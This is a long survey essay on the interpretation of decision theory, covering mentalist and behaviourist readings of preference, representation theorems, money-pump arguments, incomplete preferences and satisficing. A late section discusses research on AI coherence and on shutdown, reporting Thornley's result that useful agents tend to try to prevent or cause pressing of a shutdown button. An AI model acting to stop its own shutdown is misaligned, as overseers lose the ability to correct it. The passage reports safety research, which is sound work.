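Economists assume that preferences are complete and transitive. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023) lists three more assumptions that they usually leave unstated: that a preference between two options doesn't depend on the context or on what else is available, that it stays much the same over the period being studied, and that people choose the option they most prefer among those they know they can have. Hausman argues that preferences must be able to satisfy all these assumptions. If Jill's moral commitments affected her choices without affecting her preferences, her preferences wouldn't determine what she chose. So a preference has to reflect everything that influences choice, apart from beliefs and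 constraints such as income.

Hausman calls such a preference a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks options, which a wish doesn't do, and subjective because it ranks them as the agent understands them. It is total, rather than partial, because it takes into account everything that matters to the agent. Jill could rank her options partially, by how much she would enjoy them or by how much they would benefit her uncle, and her total ranking combines these with her other considerations. That ranking doesn't have to be wise, and parts of it may rest on a whim and change as soon as she reconsiders.

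Erik Angner, a philosopher of economics, objected that people don't form preferences by weighing every consideration against every other. Hausman agrees that nobody could do this. Whether Jack prefers one scoop of ice cream or two depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet and whether the ice cream might drip on his suit. A ranking that held in every context would have to compare complete states of the world. Hausman therefore treats complete and transitive preferences as an idealisation, which is close to the truth when the options are few and the context is stable, as when someone picks a car from a shortlist.

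He thinks economists need these evaluations because past choices alone are a poor guide to new ones. A voter chooses which candidate to vote for, but her preference about who wins explains her vote, and she doesn't choose who wins. Her past votes help predict how she will vote between two new candidates only as evidence of what she thinks about policies and personalities. A behaviourist could reply that past votes already show which policies attract her, but few voters have voted in enough elections, with enough variety in the candidates, for that to be true.

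Richard Bradley gives a more demanding account, on which preferences are judgements about which option is more desirable, all things considered. Thoma says philosophers usually combine this account with the idea that decision theory is a theory of deliberation. The agent must have reached the judgement by reasoning at some point and be able to bring it to mind, though she doesn't have to be thinking of it when she acts. On this reading, completeness requires her to have considered every option she might ever face and made up her mind about each pair.

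### Preferences as unobservables

Dietrich and List are functionalists, so they identify mental states by what those states do. A belief represents the world to the agent, and a preference motivates her to act. A mental state can have different physical makeups and still be the same state, just as a program can run on different machines. An economist can therefore say that Franz prefers coffee without describing his neurons.

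Dietrich and List argue that such states are real by comparing them to electrons. Nobody can see an electron, but physicists can see the trail of droplets it leaves in a cloud chamber, and their best theories can be true only if electrons exist. Dietrich and List think we should likewise treat the mental states in our best theories of human behaviour as real. They accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, a theory could be about minds even if choices were the only evidence for it.

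People who hold this view don't claim that every feature of a utility function corresponds to something in the agent's mind. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, so most economists would say there is no fact about whether one outcome has twice the utility of another.

The comparison shows that a respectable science can postulate things that nobody observes, but it doesn't show that economics has to postulate mental states. By Dietrich and List's definition, a theory is committed to whatever exists in all of its admissible interpretations, so its commitments depend on which interpretations we admit. Gul and Pesendorfer would admit one that contains only options and choices. To rule it out, a mentalist needs evidence that mental states explain something that patterns in choices don't. Linguistics has evidence of this kind. Children hardly ever make certain grammatical mistakes that they would make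 if they learned by random trial and error, which is a reason to think that they are born with some capacity for processing language.

### Preferences without a mind

In *Preferences*, Guala agrees with the functionalists that very different things can produce the same preference. But he takes preferences to be dispositions, and concludes that they aren't always mental. Suppose Tony once got food poisoning from a pepperoni pizza and has refused pepperoni three times since. The first time he felt sick at the thought of it, the second time he remembered the poisoning and decided against it, and the third time he avoided it out of habit. Guala thinks Tony had the same preference all three times, although the causes were different.

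All of Tony's causes are psychological, but Guala also gives a case with causes that aren't. A buyer compares three cars, X, Y and Z, two at a time, and chooses whichever wins on more criteria. X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price, so the buyer prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If three members of a hiring committee rank three candidates in the same orders as the cars rank on comfort, speed and price, and vote on two at a time, the committee's preferences form the same cycle. The buyer needs help weighing comfort against price, whereas the committee needs a different voting rule. Guala suggests the slogan "sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

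A functionalist could answer that committees have minds too. Guala thinks this would be useful only if a single science could explain the preferences of people, committees, robots and hermit crabs, which put up with more electric shocks before leaving a good shell than a poor one. He doubts there will be such a science. Hausman accepts the criticism and now says his account covers only human preferences. They differ less about humans, since Guala agrees that human preferences have mainly psychological causes.

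### Acting from commitment

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that one preference ranking is too simple to describe how people choose. He distinguished three motives: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment (Peter and Schmid, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, 2005). *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of hearing that someone is being tortured. Your concern is sympathy if the news makes you feel sick, and commitment if it doesn't make you any worse off but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it.

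A person who acts from commitment may knowingly choose an outcome that is worse for her and that she doesn't prefer in the ordinary sense. We then can't infer from her choices what is good for her or what she would like. Sen proposed adding metarankings, which are rankings of preference rankings. For example, a smoker might rank a non-smoker's preferences above her own.

Hausman agrees with Sen about people's motives but denies that preferring something means thinking it better for oneself. Abigail can prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while knowing that the result won't affect her interests. Similarly, someone who gives up her evenings to campaign against torture prefers campaigning to staying at home, once we count everything that matters to her. Commitment helps shape her preferences. Hausman (2005) had already argued in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* that economists should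 use a single concept of preference and study the many factors that determine it.

Sen and Hausman could agree on every fact about the campaigner and still disagree about whether she acted against her preferences. An advantage of Hausman's usage is that preferences and beliefs are enough to predict choices. But as Beck points out, this usage also makes "people choose what they prefer" almost true by definition. Most people would say that a dieter who gives in to a slice of cake has acted against what she wants. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object to counting the impulse as part of her utility. If utility includes every impulse and habit that gets in the way of what people want, it becomes "the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and the claim that people maximise it is nearly trivial.

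### Coffee one day, tea the next

Thoma argues that even people who want common-sense explanations of choices should not treat the preferences in decision models as mental states. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though both are available each day. Her flatmate's simple explanation is that Thoma likes the taste of coffee better, but had an important meeting on the second day and thought tea would keep her calmer.

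The flatmate tries to build a decision model with two outcomes, "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea". He can't say that Thoma is indifferent between them, because on each day she would have made the same choice even if he had mislaid the drink she wanted and she had to look for it. So in this model she strictly prefers coffee to tea and also tea to coffee, which no consistent ranking allows. To fix this, he has to include the meeting and the caffeine in the descriptions of the outcomes. For the model to work on other days too, he must add how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running out, whether she is late and whether she is trying to impress a visitor who drinks tea.

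The model therefore contains preferences between very detailed outcomes, while the flatmate's explanation cites simple desires for a nice taste and calm nerves. Thoma thinks the simple desires alone explain the choice. Suppose a child says she swapped one picture card for another "because I preferred it". We don't know whether she liked the picture or needed the card to complete a set. Replacing "it" with a full description of the card wouldn't help, since we couldn't tell which features she chose it for and which she put up with. We might work this out from the pattern of her swaps, but then we don't need to assume that the preferences in the pattern are mental states.

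Thoma also doubts that people usually have such detailed preferences. For example, half asleep on a quiet morning, she thinks of coffee and makes some. She has never formed a view about coffee on a day with no meeting, enough milk and no visitors. Her choices can still be consistent, because if she had had a meeting, she would have thought of her nerves. Some psychological theories describe choice similarly. In one, the agent considers one feature of an option at a time, her attention moving at random between features, and chooses as soon as the accumulated evaluation reaches a threshold.

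Hausman replies that the flatmate can add just enough detail for his purpose, distinguishing mornings when staying calm matters from mornings when it doesn't and ignoring the rest. Hausman adds that treating preferences as mere choices wouldn't solve the flatmate's problem, because he would still be surprised when Thoma had a sore throat and drank tea on a quiet day. Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, accepts that a modeller may leave out irrelevant detail. But she argues that nothing guarantees that the level of detail that makes someone's choices consistent will also make sense of that person's mind.

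Beck questions the assumption that a preference must work like an everyday desire. Functionalists often use a scientific theory to specify what a mental state does, and economics could play this role for preferences. Thoma's preference would then be the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, including parts that she isn't aware of and parts that do nothing on a quiet day. Beck admits that this explains little about a single choice, but he thinks it explains more about a large set of choices, because it rules out any mechanism that couldn't have produced all of them.

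To show what behaviourists miss, Beck imagines an observer who sees the agent only on quiet days. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits everything the observer has seen but gets the mechanism wrong. The example works against behaviourists who count only actual choices. Those who also count what Thoma would choose can say that the function is wrong because she would drink tea before a meeting. Hausman thinks this reply abandons behaviourism, because what she would choose is not a choice, and to predict it an economist must attribute to her now a disposition to choose tea if she believed certain things. He counts that disposition as a mental preference, though Guala would call it only a disposition. This dispute leaves Thoma's complaint about the child with the cards unanswered. Whether or not the detailed preference for tea is mental, the flatmate learns more from hearing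 that she wanted to stay calm.

### What a representation theorem leaves open

Savage's theorem assigns an agent one probability function and the utilities that go with it, but these need not be her actual beliefs and desires. The theorem therefore supports the mentalist less than it can seem to. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to a bank machine, which we can represent as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though it is a machine.

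Meacham and Weisberg also tell a story about Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. They use "preferences" to mean dispositions to act, and Holmes's don't change. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and thinks he knows how, yet he still acts to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, but these no longer describe his beliefs and desires. Someone might object that nobody could be in such a state, but Meacham and Weisberg answer that this assumes a connection between mind and choice that the theorem doesn't establish.

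The uniqueness in the theorem is also narrower than it sounds. Only one *probability* function fits the agent's preferences if she maximises *expected utility*. Meacham and Weisberg give an example of a different function that ranks events in the same order. If *p* is the probability of an event, let

*f* = 1/(1 − *p*) − 2,

and let *f* be infinite when *p* is 1. This is not a probability function. It gives an impossible event −1 and a fair coin's landing heads 0, and the values of exclusive events don't add up in the right way.

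Suppose two cooks have the same utilities for the six-egg omelette and the other outcomes. One has ordinary probabilities and maximises expected utility. The other has beliefs whose strengths are given by *f*, and she weights each utility by (*f* + 1)/(*f* + 2), or by 1 when *f* is infinite. The table shows their beliefs about the sixth egg.

| State | First cook's belief, *p* | Second cook's belief, *f* | Second cook's weight, (*f* + 1)/(*f* + 2) |
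|---|---|---|---|
| Egg good | 0.9 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Egg rotten | 0.1 | −0.89 | 0.1 |

Breaking the egg into the bowl scores 9 for both cooks. The weight always equals *p*, so the cooks agree about every act in every decision, and no one could tell from their choices which cook is which.

In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda held that the cooks differ only in notation, like two thermometers marked in Celsius and Fahrenheit. He thought that only the features shared by every representation of an agent's preferences are real. On his account, the cook really does think a good egg more likely than a rotten one, but the numbers depend on the scale we choose. Meacham and Weisberg object that we then can't say that she thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, or that she is more confident than her neighbour, and they think such facts matter. For example, anyone asked to stake a prize on either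 2 + 2 = 4 or George W. Bush being an alien would answer at once, but would need longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one.

Zynda's view can recover some of this if the agent also has beliefs about coin tosses. A cook may think a rotten egg is less likely than three heads in a row, while a neighbour thinks it is more likely. They then differ in confidence, at least if both regard the coin as fair. These comparisons use only each person's ranking of events by likelihood. They don't show that either person has the beliefs we infer from her bets, and Holmes would make the same bets before and after the blow.

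A mentalist therefore needs a further premise, which Meacham and Weisberg call Representation Accuracy: when a unique probability function and utility function represent an agent's preferences, they describe her actual beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this premise is either unsupported or empty. As a claim about psychology, it concerns agents who satisfy all the axioms, and we have no evidence about such agents because real people regularly violate the axioms. For example, many people would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. Claiming only that expected utility theory is roughly true of people doesn't help much, because cumulative prospect theory and other rivals predict their choices better.

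A mentalist could instead define "belief" and "utility" as whatever the theorem assigns, which would make the premise true. But then the words would no longer refer to the confidence and desire in Lewis's platitudes, and anyone who breaks the axioms would have no beliefs or utilities.

Meacham and Weisberg prefer to start with the ordinary ideas of confidence and desire and let psychologists find out how these states work and whether numbers can represent them. This fits with Dietrich and List's view that economists should use evidence besides choices, such as what people say and how their bodies react. Beliefs and desires affect feelings and memory as well as actions, so they can have effects that no bet would reveal. For example, Holmes still keeps Adler safe after the blow to his head, but he would be disappointed to hear that he had succeeded.

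## The view that the model sets a standard of consistent choice

Savage used his axioms to check and correct his own decisions, and many philosophers and economists think this is the main use of decision theory. On this normative reading, the axioms describe how an agent's preferences ought to fit together, whatever the preferences are about. A cook may love eggs or hate them, and she may care more about clean saucers than about breakfast. Her preferences are at fault only if they are inconsistent, as when she prefers the saucer to the bowl, the bowl to the bin and the bin to the saucer. The axioms then require her to give up at least one of these preferences, but she must work out which.

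Someone who holds this view has to explain why breaking an axiom is a mistake and not just an unusual taste.

### What the standard applies to

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) argues that the right reading of the model depends on what we use it for. He prefers the mentalistic reading for describing people, but he thinks we can't use the model to judge choices without the behaviouristic reading, on which utilities and probabilities merely represent the agent's preferences.

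An example partly supports his claim about judging choices. Suppose we could measure the strength of a cook's desires directly, and it was 10 for a six-egg omelette, 5 for a five-egg omelette and 0 for no omelette. She chooses a certain five-egg omelette over a 60% chance of a six-egg one. The gamble has an average desire of 6, so by this measure she has made the worse choice. But her preferences may satisfy every axiom. If she is indifferent between a certain five-egg omelette and an 80% chance of a six-egg one, her preferences are represented by a utility function that keeps the 10 and the 0 but gives the five-egg omelette an 8. The axioms provide no reason to maximise average strength of desire. They support maximising expected utility only if utility is whatever number represents her preferences, and anyone who obeys the axioms maximises that automatically.

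This argument is about utilities and leaves open what preferences are. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends all the axioms as requirements of rationality, but takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in one's mind if one compared them. So one can treat utilities as mere representations and still think preferences are mental. Okasha's claim about description also has exceptions. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) treats preferences as dispositions to choose in order to predict what AI systems will do, without asking whether the systems have minds. Treating preferences as mental matters more for explaining choices than for predicting them.

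It also matters to a cook who has found a cycle in her preferences and wants to fix it. No utility function fits a cycle, so she can't use utilities to fix it and has to think again about what she wants from breakfast.

### The dean's three contracts

The best-known argument that inconsistency is a mistake uses a money pump, a series of trades that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that leaves her worse off by her own preferences. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a university dean has three contracts on his desk. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the first offers a higher rank for only slightly less money, but she prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. She already holds A, and the dean wants a $20 bribe for every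 swap.

| Round | Gives up | Receives | Why she accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | much better pay | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | higher rank, slightly less pay | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | higher rank, slightly less pay | $60 |

After three rounds she has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again. The exact fee isn't important, because Gustafsson assumes only that someone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least a tiny amount to get it.

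Cycles like this can arise from ordinary preferences. Gustafsson also describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three.

The candidate can escape this version of the pump by thinking ahead. Suppose she knows that the dean will make at most three offers and will stop as soon as she refuses one. If she reaches the third offer she will take it, so accepting the second means ending up with A and a $60 loss. She prefers C to A, so she pays $20 for C and refuses the second offer. Working back from the last choice in this way is called backward induction.

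Gustafsson then rearranges the offers so that she loses money because she thinks ahead. The dean first offers to let her keep contract A and make no further offers if she pays him $20. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that, he will offer to swap A for C at no charge. She would accept C at the last stage, so at the second stage she is choosing between B and C, and she would take B. Refusing to pay at the start would therefore leave her with B. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so she pays the dean, even though she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

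Few people will ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situations she happens to face. On this view, if her preferences would force her to pay for nothing in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. Someone who values consistency only for its practical benefits has no reason to accept this inference.

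### Thinking ahead and sticking to a plan

The pump for independence works in a similar way. Suppose that a cook prefers six eggs with a saucer to wash to five eggs with no saucer, but breaks the axiom by reversing this preference when she will get the eggs only if a coin lands heads and will go to a restaurant if it lands tails. She holds a ticket for five eggs on heads and the restaurant on tails. A trader tells her that if the coin lands heads, he will offer to exchange her five eggs for six and a saucer. She knows that she would accept, so her ticket is in effect a six-egg ticket, which she likes less. She therefore pays the trader a penny now not to make the offer. However the coin lands, she is a penny worse off than if she had paid nothing and refused the exchange. A related pump works on people with the preferences that Allais described.

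These arguments assume that the agent will choose rationally later on, and that she knows this, at least for the stages she can reach without first making a mistake. They also assume what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which means that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what the agent can still get, and not on what she has passed up.

The second assumption rules out an obvious defence, in which the candidate plans to keep contract A whatever the dean offers and then sticks to the plan. Gustafsson examines six ways of doing this and rejects them all. If she sticks to the plan when she would prefer to take C, she acts against her own preferences. If she changes her preferences to fit the plan, she concedes that the old ones needed changing. She might instead value keeping her plans for its own sake, so that "A, having kept my plan" is a different outcome from plain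 A. Gustafsson replies that a past decision gives her no reason to act once the reasons for it have gone. He also thinks it is irrational to care about avoiding money pumps for its own sake.

This last reply is a problem for the normative reading, which was supposed to leave people free to prefer whatever they like. A candidate who hates being exploited more than she wants a bigger salary can refuse every offer without acting against her preferences. To save the money-pump argument, Gustafsson has to say she shouldn't have that preference, and he accepts that this departs from a purely formal theory.

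Others object that money-pump arguments would also count sensible preferences as irrational. In one example, someone is offered an endless series of swaps. Each adds a little money, but anyone who accepts them all must pay back everything and more. Someone with sensible preferences seems bound to accept each swap and lose. Gustafsson answers that thinking ahead prevents this. If rationality required her to accept all the later offers, she would see that accepting the first one leads to a loss, so rationality can't require her to accept them all.

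His arguments also depend on one another. The argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and the argument for independence, in the form the expected utility theorem needs, assumes both. The argument for continuity assumes all three, and even then Gustafsson gets only what he calls almost a money pump. His example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one but won't accept even the smallest risk of sudden death to get the second. She would pay a fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-million risk, and the same sum to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. She gets something for her money, though the price may seem excessive. Without completeness, Gustafsson still has arguments against cyclic preferences and for a weak form of independence, but these aren't enough for the theorem.

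### When neither option ranks above the other

Suppose the director of a charity can fund either a course that teaches 100 people to read or a clinic that helps 100 people live to sixty, and she prefers neither to the other. She may be indifferent, in which case any small change should decide her choice. If the course shrinks to 99 places, she will choose the clinic. Or she may be unable to rank the two, and then she might still be unable to rank them after the course loses a place, even though she prefers 100 places to 99.

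Gustafsson calls this second condition a preferential gap. Completeness rules out such gaps but allows indifference. Savage's test of adding a tiny bonus to one option can help distinguish indifference from a gap, because the bonus makes an indifferent agent choose that option but may leave an agent with a gap still undecided.

The director's preferences can be complete even if she hasn't thought about every pair of options. Gustafsson compares her to a calculator, which can work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every sum. Her preferences are incomplete only if, after comparing two options, she would still rank neither at least as high as the other.

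Let A be the course with 100 places, A-minus the course with 99, and B the clinic. The director has A, and someone offers her B for it. She doesn't prefer A to B, so her preferences don't rule out the swap. Someone then offers her A-minus for B, and her preferences don't rule out that swap either. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with the course she started with, but with one fewer place. A director who was indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A-minus, so she would refuse the second swap.

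The director doesn't have to lose the place, though. She might keep the clinic, and then the trader has only exchanged one good project for another. Gustafsson thinks a careful agent should refuse the first swap, because it could lead to something worse than A and can't lead to anything she prefers to A. He then builds a longer pump that exploits this caution. The director still starts with A, and she gets each later offer only if she has refused the one before.

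1. She can take 99 places and end the offers.
2. She can take 98 places and end the offers.
3. She can take the clinic and end the offers.
4. She can take a clinic for 99 patients, or keep her original 100 places.

At the fourth offer, she might choose either option. Refusing the full clinic at the third offer could therefore leave her with a smaller clinic and can't get her anything she prefers to the full one, so a cautious director takes the full clinic. This means that her choice at the second offer is between 98 places and the full clinic, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with 98 places and can't get her anything she prefers to 99. So she takes the 99 places, although she could have kept all 100 by refusing every offer.

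In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed that agents can protect themselves by never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. In the two-step pump, the director has given up 100 places, so she refuses the 99 and keeps the clinic. In the longer pump, she won't take 98 places after refusing 99, and she won't take the smaller clinic after refusing the full one. If she refuses the first offer, she can now end up only with the full clinic or all 100 places, so she no longer has a reason to settle for 99.

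The rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. Suppose the rule forbids an option because it is worse than A, which she turned down, and the only alternative is worse still. By transitivity, the alternative is also worse than A. Everything she could get by turning A down was therefore worse than A, so an agent who thinks ahead would have kept A.

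Gustafsson rejects a similar rule, which requires an agent to follow her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. He argues that once the 100 places are gone, they are a sunk cost and give the director no reason to reject the 99. He concludes that she should be cautious at the start even if she is certain she will stick to her plan later, and he admits that this may seem puzzling. This is a serious weakness in his argument. Rationality may not require the director to follow Thornley's rule, but it doesn't forbid her to, since the rule only settles choices between options she can't rank. If she knows she will follow it, being cautious at the start means giving up a place to guard against a choice she won't make.

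### Will capable machines become consistent?

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used money pumps to argue that an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy open to it would have done strictly better. He concluded that a sufficiently advanced machine would, by default, look to us as if it at least roughly maximised expected utility. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* limits the claim to inconsistencies that people could predict. Strong and general optimisation should remove these, because the machine can also easily find a mistake that people can predict.

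One of Yudkowsky's examples is a hospital administrator called Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he buys the transplant instead of ten dialysis machines, 29 more people die. To avoid waste like this, he must act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he finds the idea repugnant.

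Robert's preferences are complete from the start, because he ranks everything by the number of lives saved. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has no such measure. She starts with eight apples and one orange, then trades the eight apples for two oranges, one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. No fixed exchange rate between the fruits makes sense of her trades, but she could avoid the loss without one. Before the last trade, she has two apples and two oranges, which she may be unable to rank against her original fruit. Under Thornley's rule she would refuse the last trade, because it would leave her with less than the eight apples and one orange she gave up.

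Thornley replies to Yudkowsky that there are no coherence theorems, if that means theorems on which any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't involve trades or losses. Yudkowsky thought the real argument was the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, on which any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some starting probabilities or does worse than a rule that does. Thornley points out that this theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps do involve losses, but they are arguments with debatable premises, including the premise that an agent with gaps in its preferences won't follow a rule like Thornley's.

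Yudkowsky had already said in a footnote that nothing in his essay was strictly a coherence theorem, and called his examples intuitive arguments that one ought to exist. His main defence is that many different results point to expected utility. That defence is weaker if the results assume completeness. Others have kept looking for a theorem, and LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, *Coherence Arguments*, includes a later one by John Wentworth and David Lorell, "A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem".

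Another answer is that agents are under pressure to choose consistently but aren't guaranteed to do so. Grace (2021) states this weaker position in the title *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, still calls von Neumann and Morgenstern's result a coherence theorem, but he bases his prediction on competition. Agents that pay to trade in circles end up poorer, so over time competition may favour agents that act as if they maximise something. This is a reason to expect fewer cycles in agents' preferences, but not yet a reason to expect fewer gaps, because an agent with gaps can avoid losses by remembering what it has turned down.

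Bales divides the argument into three premises: that money pumps support every axiom, that highly capable AI systems won't be vulnerable to them, and that knowing these systems maximise expected utility would help us to predict them. He rejects all three. He rejects the first because nobody has found a true money pump for continuity, and the third because any behaviour fits some utility function unless we limit which functions to consider.

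Bales disputes the second premise, arguing that immunity to money pumps is less valuable than it seems. To run a pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. Most real exploitation works through fraud, threats or better information, and satisfying the axioms does not prevent these. Achieving immunity also takes effort that developers could put into making a system better at something useful, such as finance, and exact calculations of expected utility become unmanageable when the descriptions of the world are detailed. Company boards that vote by majority can have cyclic preferences, like Guala's hiring committee, yet they survive in highly competitive markets.

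Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness, though only in a note. He suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is to model how an AI system behaves, whereas Thornley asks whether the system really decides by maximising expected utility. The charity director's choices are a problem for this suggestion. On Monday she swaps 100 places for the clinic and then refuses to swap the clinic for 99 places. On Tuesday, having turned nothing down, she chooses 99 places over the clinic. A complete and transitive ranking that fits these choices would have to put the clinic at least as high as 100 places and 99 places at least as high as the clinic. It would therefore have to put 99 places at least as high as 100. An observer can avoid this only by including what she has already turned down in the description of each option.

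Bales ends with a weaker claim, that the risk of exploitation pushes AI systems towards behaving roughly like expected utility maximisers, especially in situations that they often face or that others could use against them. The money pumps support a claim of about this strength. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that this pressure can act only on systems that have preferences their choices could frustrate.

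### Leaving gaps on purpose

If capable machines don't need complete preferences, their designers can ask whether they should have them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that safe systems must at least be able to handle gaps in the preferences of the people they serve. They study a robot that tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn them from her choices. If she is fully rational, the robot always does best to leave the final decision to her. If she makes mistakes, it will stay under her supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants.

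Developers commonly train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and people have to pick one even if they can't rank the two. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone in this position will look prone to error, because she may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A robot that mistakes her inability to rank options for error then has less reason to defer to her. The researchers conclude that such systems should not assume that people's preferences are complete.

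Benavoli and colleagues also discuss how to design a useful agent that lets people switch it off. Thornley has proved that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, and that an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. He also proved that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. A preference gap between the two outcomes would remove both motives, but Benavoli and colleagues choose to drop continuity instead. They give the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no amount of success at the agent's task can outweigh disobeying it.

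Like the person who won't risk her life for a second candy bar, this agent would give up a fixed amount of useful work to avoid even the smallest chance of disobeying. A designer might be happy with that. But if every available action carried a slightly different chance of disobedience, the agent would always choose the action with the lowest chance, whatever its task.

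## Views that start from the limits of real decision makers

In Savage's model, the agent can think for as long as it likes without using up any resources. People have limited information, time and computing power, and researchers call choice under those limits bounded rationality. They disagree about what people with these limits should take from the ideal model. Some say people should look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. Others look for the best way to choose when thinking itself uses up time and computing power. A more recent view is that the model is useful for explaining behaviour, but people who try to imitate it may do worse.

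### Stopping at good enough

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), listed what people would have to do to choose as the standard theory describes. They would have to foresee every outcome of every option, rank all the outcomes, and attach a probability to each uncertain one. Simon found no evidence that people do this in any complicated choice, though he couldn't rule out that the unconscious mind is better at it. He introduced the term "bounded rationality" two years later, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper.

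Economists now call Simon's alternative satisficing. The chooser sets an aspiration level, the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes. She examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets the level. Her level rises if satisfactory options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find.

In Simon's example, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before she sees the next, so she may never get to choose between $16,000 and $25,000. This makes it less odd to treat the two as equally satisfactory, even though any sensible seller would rather have $25,000.

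When outcomes are uncertain, an option is satisfactory only if all its possible outcomes are. Suppose that Savage's cook would be satisfied with any omelette of at least five eggs. Breaking the sixth egg into a saucer guarantees such an omelette, and so does throwing the egg away, but breaking it into the bowl doesn't. She can therefore reject the bowl without knowing how likely a rotten egg is or how much she minds washing a saucer. But she takes the first satisfactory act she thinks of, which may not be the best. If she throws the egg away, and the chance that it is rotten is 10%, her expected utility is 7.55, compared with 9 for breaking it into the bowl.

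Such a procedure can greatly reduce the effort of choosing. Simon tried a similar one on two positions from the middle of a chess game. Looking eight moves ahead for each player gives about 10²⁴ legal sequences. He needed to examine fewer than 100 because he looked for a clearly winning position and checked only the replies that might prevent it.

Satisficing also works for people who can't rank all their options. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige may not know how much salary would make up for a bad climate. Under Simon's approach, she can set a minimum level for each and accept the first job that meets all three. The drawback is that she will turn down a job in a slightly too rainy city, however much it pays.

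If no option is satisfactory, a decision maker can lower her standards or look for options she hasn't considered. Simon gave friends and students a problem in which one option could lead to either a very large profit or ruin, and nobody could calculate the odds. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the options he allowed, and tried to invent safer ones.

### A manager with several goals

The economist Reinhard Selten developed Simon's ideas into a theory of how people adjust several aspirations at once. In a lecture published by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he argued that nobody can satisfy the axioms of the standard theory, because checking preferences or probability judgements for consistency is NP-complete. No known method for such a problem stays fast as the number of judgements grows. The argument works against trying to make all one's judgements consistent at once. It has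 less force against Savage's advice to apply the theory inside a small world, where there are few judgements to check.

Selten's theory, aspiration adaptation, has no utility function. Suppose a manager cares about profit and market share, and adjusts her targets in steps of $100,000 and five percentage points. She starts with targets of $300,000 and 20%, and her staff tell her that both are feasible. Profit seems more urgent, so she tries $400,000, which is also feasible. Market share now seems more urgent, so she tries 25%, and that is feasible too. She goes back to profit and tries $500,000, but that isn't feasible, so she tries a 30% share instead and finds that it is. If neither target can go up another step, she stops and carries out the plan. If her first targets had not been feasible, she would have lowered one of them until the plan was feasible and then tried to raise the targets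 again. She never asks whether a different mixture of profit and market share would have been better.

Selten tested this with a computer simulation in which people ran a monopoly for fifty periods and earned money in proportion to their total profit. They knew which variables affected which and where effects were delayed, but not how large any effect was. They chose their own short-term goals, such as the current period's profit or brand awareness, and the computer told them whether their targets were feasible. In 92% of cases they settled on more than one goal. As the theory predicts, they usually raised exactly one target when there was room for improvement and lowered exactly one when the targets were out of reach. The most successful participant earned more than 94% of the maximum profit, calculated with full knowledge of the market.

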